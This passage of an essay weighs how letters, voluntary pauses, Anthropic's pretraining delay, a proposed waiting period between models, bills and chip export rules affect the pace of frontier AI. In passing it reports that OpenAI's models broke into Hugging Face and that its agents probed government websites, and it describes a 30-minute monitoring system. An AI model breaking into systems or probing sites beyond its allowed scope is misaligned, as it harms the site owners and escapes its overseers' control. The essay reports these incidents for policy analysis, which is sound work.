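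The letter alone did not change the technology or its timing, but it may have made later agreements easier. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies to prisoners who would both gain by cooperating but who each do better by betraying the other. In a true prisoner's dilemma, a company that learns its rival will slow down has no reason to do the same, so only inspections and penalties help. But some companies may prefer to slow down as long as the others do. These companies need assurance more than punishment, and a public letter can provide some. John Schulman said he signed the letter because it helped establish "common knowledge" that coordination might be necessary.

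Accidents had a quicker effect. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, Altman said that the incident had forced the company to pause training. Liu (2026), in *“急踩刹车”* (“Slamming on the Brakes”), reported in August that OpenAI had suspended reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and that its largest planned run was still on hold. Altman expected the delay to affect later releases but not the next one. The company also built a monitoring system meant to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of suspicious behaviour. The system uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as the activity it monitors. In September, after its agents probed government websites in unexpected ways, OpenAI paused training for the second time in three months, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*.

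These pauses changed the timing of some models and how closely the company watched them, but outsiders can't easily tell how much of this was due to caution. Liu quotes sceptics who suspected that "paused for safety" could become a convenient description of a training run that was going badly.

Anthropic then delayed a model even though no accident had occurred. In September, Amodei had called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) for slower progress so that work on preventing risks could keep up. In November he announced that Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, to protect the model better against theft and to improve its alignment (how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend). Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that more than 100 technical employees were moving to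 such work. The company had also held back general releases of new frontier models until it got better at detecting misuse.

This decision changed the timing, and the extra safety work may change the model. The decision is also a small example of what Jedlička describes, because the company was responding to a danger it expected rather than one that had occurred. But a six-week delay is far short of a social singularity, and a few executives made the decision without a mass movement behind them.

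Competition limits how much longer a company can delay on its own. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If a company is three months ahead, a six-week delay uses up half its lead, and a three-month delay uses up all of it. He considers a general pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

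Amodei also thinks competition can reward caution. He asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of one of its safety practices to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies become much more interested in the practice after hearing this from a few candidates. If he is right, what competition selects for depends partly on what employees and customers value, which Dafoe's emphasis on wealth and military power can obscure. But Amodei admits that a leading company also speeds up the whole field, and Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic draws its rivals into a race to superintelligence as well as a race to be safe.

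### What a waiting period would do

In the November essay, Amodei proposed a federal law with five elements: risk assessments, outside testing and audits, evaluators working inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and control of the overall pace. For the speed limit, he suggested that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Anthropic has begun with a voluntary wait of 14 days, which is far shorter, as Parekh (2026) notes in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*.

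If AI research becomes very fast, the length of the waiting period makes a large difference. Suppose every new model doubles capability and the research itself takes no time, so the waiting period is the only delay.

| Wait after each model | New models in a year | Growth in capability in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 26 | About 67 million times |
| 60 days | 6 | 64 times |
| 90 days | 4 | 16 times |

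All three waits rule out infinite growth in a finite time, but a 14-day wait would leave people very little chance of keeping up. Training and testing still take months. If a company needs six months for each new model, a 14-day wait adds about 8 per cent to that time and a 90-day wait adds about half. These figures overstate the effect, since researchers can keep using the previous model while they wait.

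Anthropic's 14 days have probably changed little so far, though Amodei calls them an experiment and may lengthen them. The proposed law has changed nothing yet, and not everyone thinks he should be designing it. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a response to the September essay, Karpf (2026) agreed that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable and that regulation can reward some uses and punish others. But he pointed out that Amodei's company was winning the race, and he objected to letting the industry police itself.

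### Laws and chips

Congress has not passed any of the three main bills on frontier AI, and so far they have not changed the technology or its timing. *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), from the AI policy publication Transformer, describes all three. Each would let the government block dangerous models, and one, the SAFE AI Act, would also let it limit how fast capabilities grow. Most of that act's measures would take 18 months to start, so even if Congress passed it at once, they would begin in mid-2028, after some forecasters expect superintelligence.

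States have led AI regulation in the United States, as Lotz (2026) notes in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. Similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect in January 2027. California's law has made companies disclose more, but there is little sign that it has changed what their models can do or when companies release them. The state's law on companion chatbots, by contrast, changed the product directly because it set requirements for what the chatbots had to do.

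The federal government has acted more forcefully against foreign rivals. Since 19 November it has required licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Chinese developers had been using such centres abroad to get around the ban on importing the chips. The Business Times reported in November, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely.

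If that happens, the rule will have changed the timing of Moonshot's models much more than Anthropic's voluntary delay changed the timing of its own. It is too early to tell, because the rule is only a few weeks old and the estimate assumes a complete loss of access. The rule could also change the technology, since developers short of computing power have more reason to look for efficient methods.

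The chip rule supports both sides of the argument. A government may be able to delay a powerful technology by months, which the strong form of determinism cannot explain. But the United States is doing so to stay ahead of a competitor, and American companies can keep going at their own pace. If Chinese manufacturers learn to make equally good chips, the United States will no longer be able to slow Chinese AI by restricting American ones. The two governments have also begun to cooperate a little. Amodei mentions that the White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, though this is far short of a treaty with inspections.
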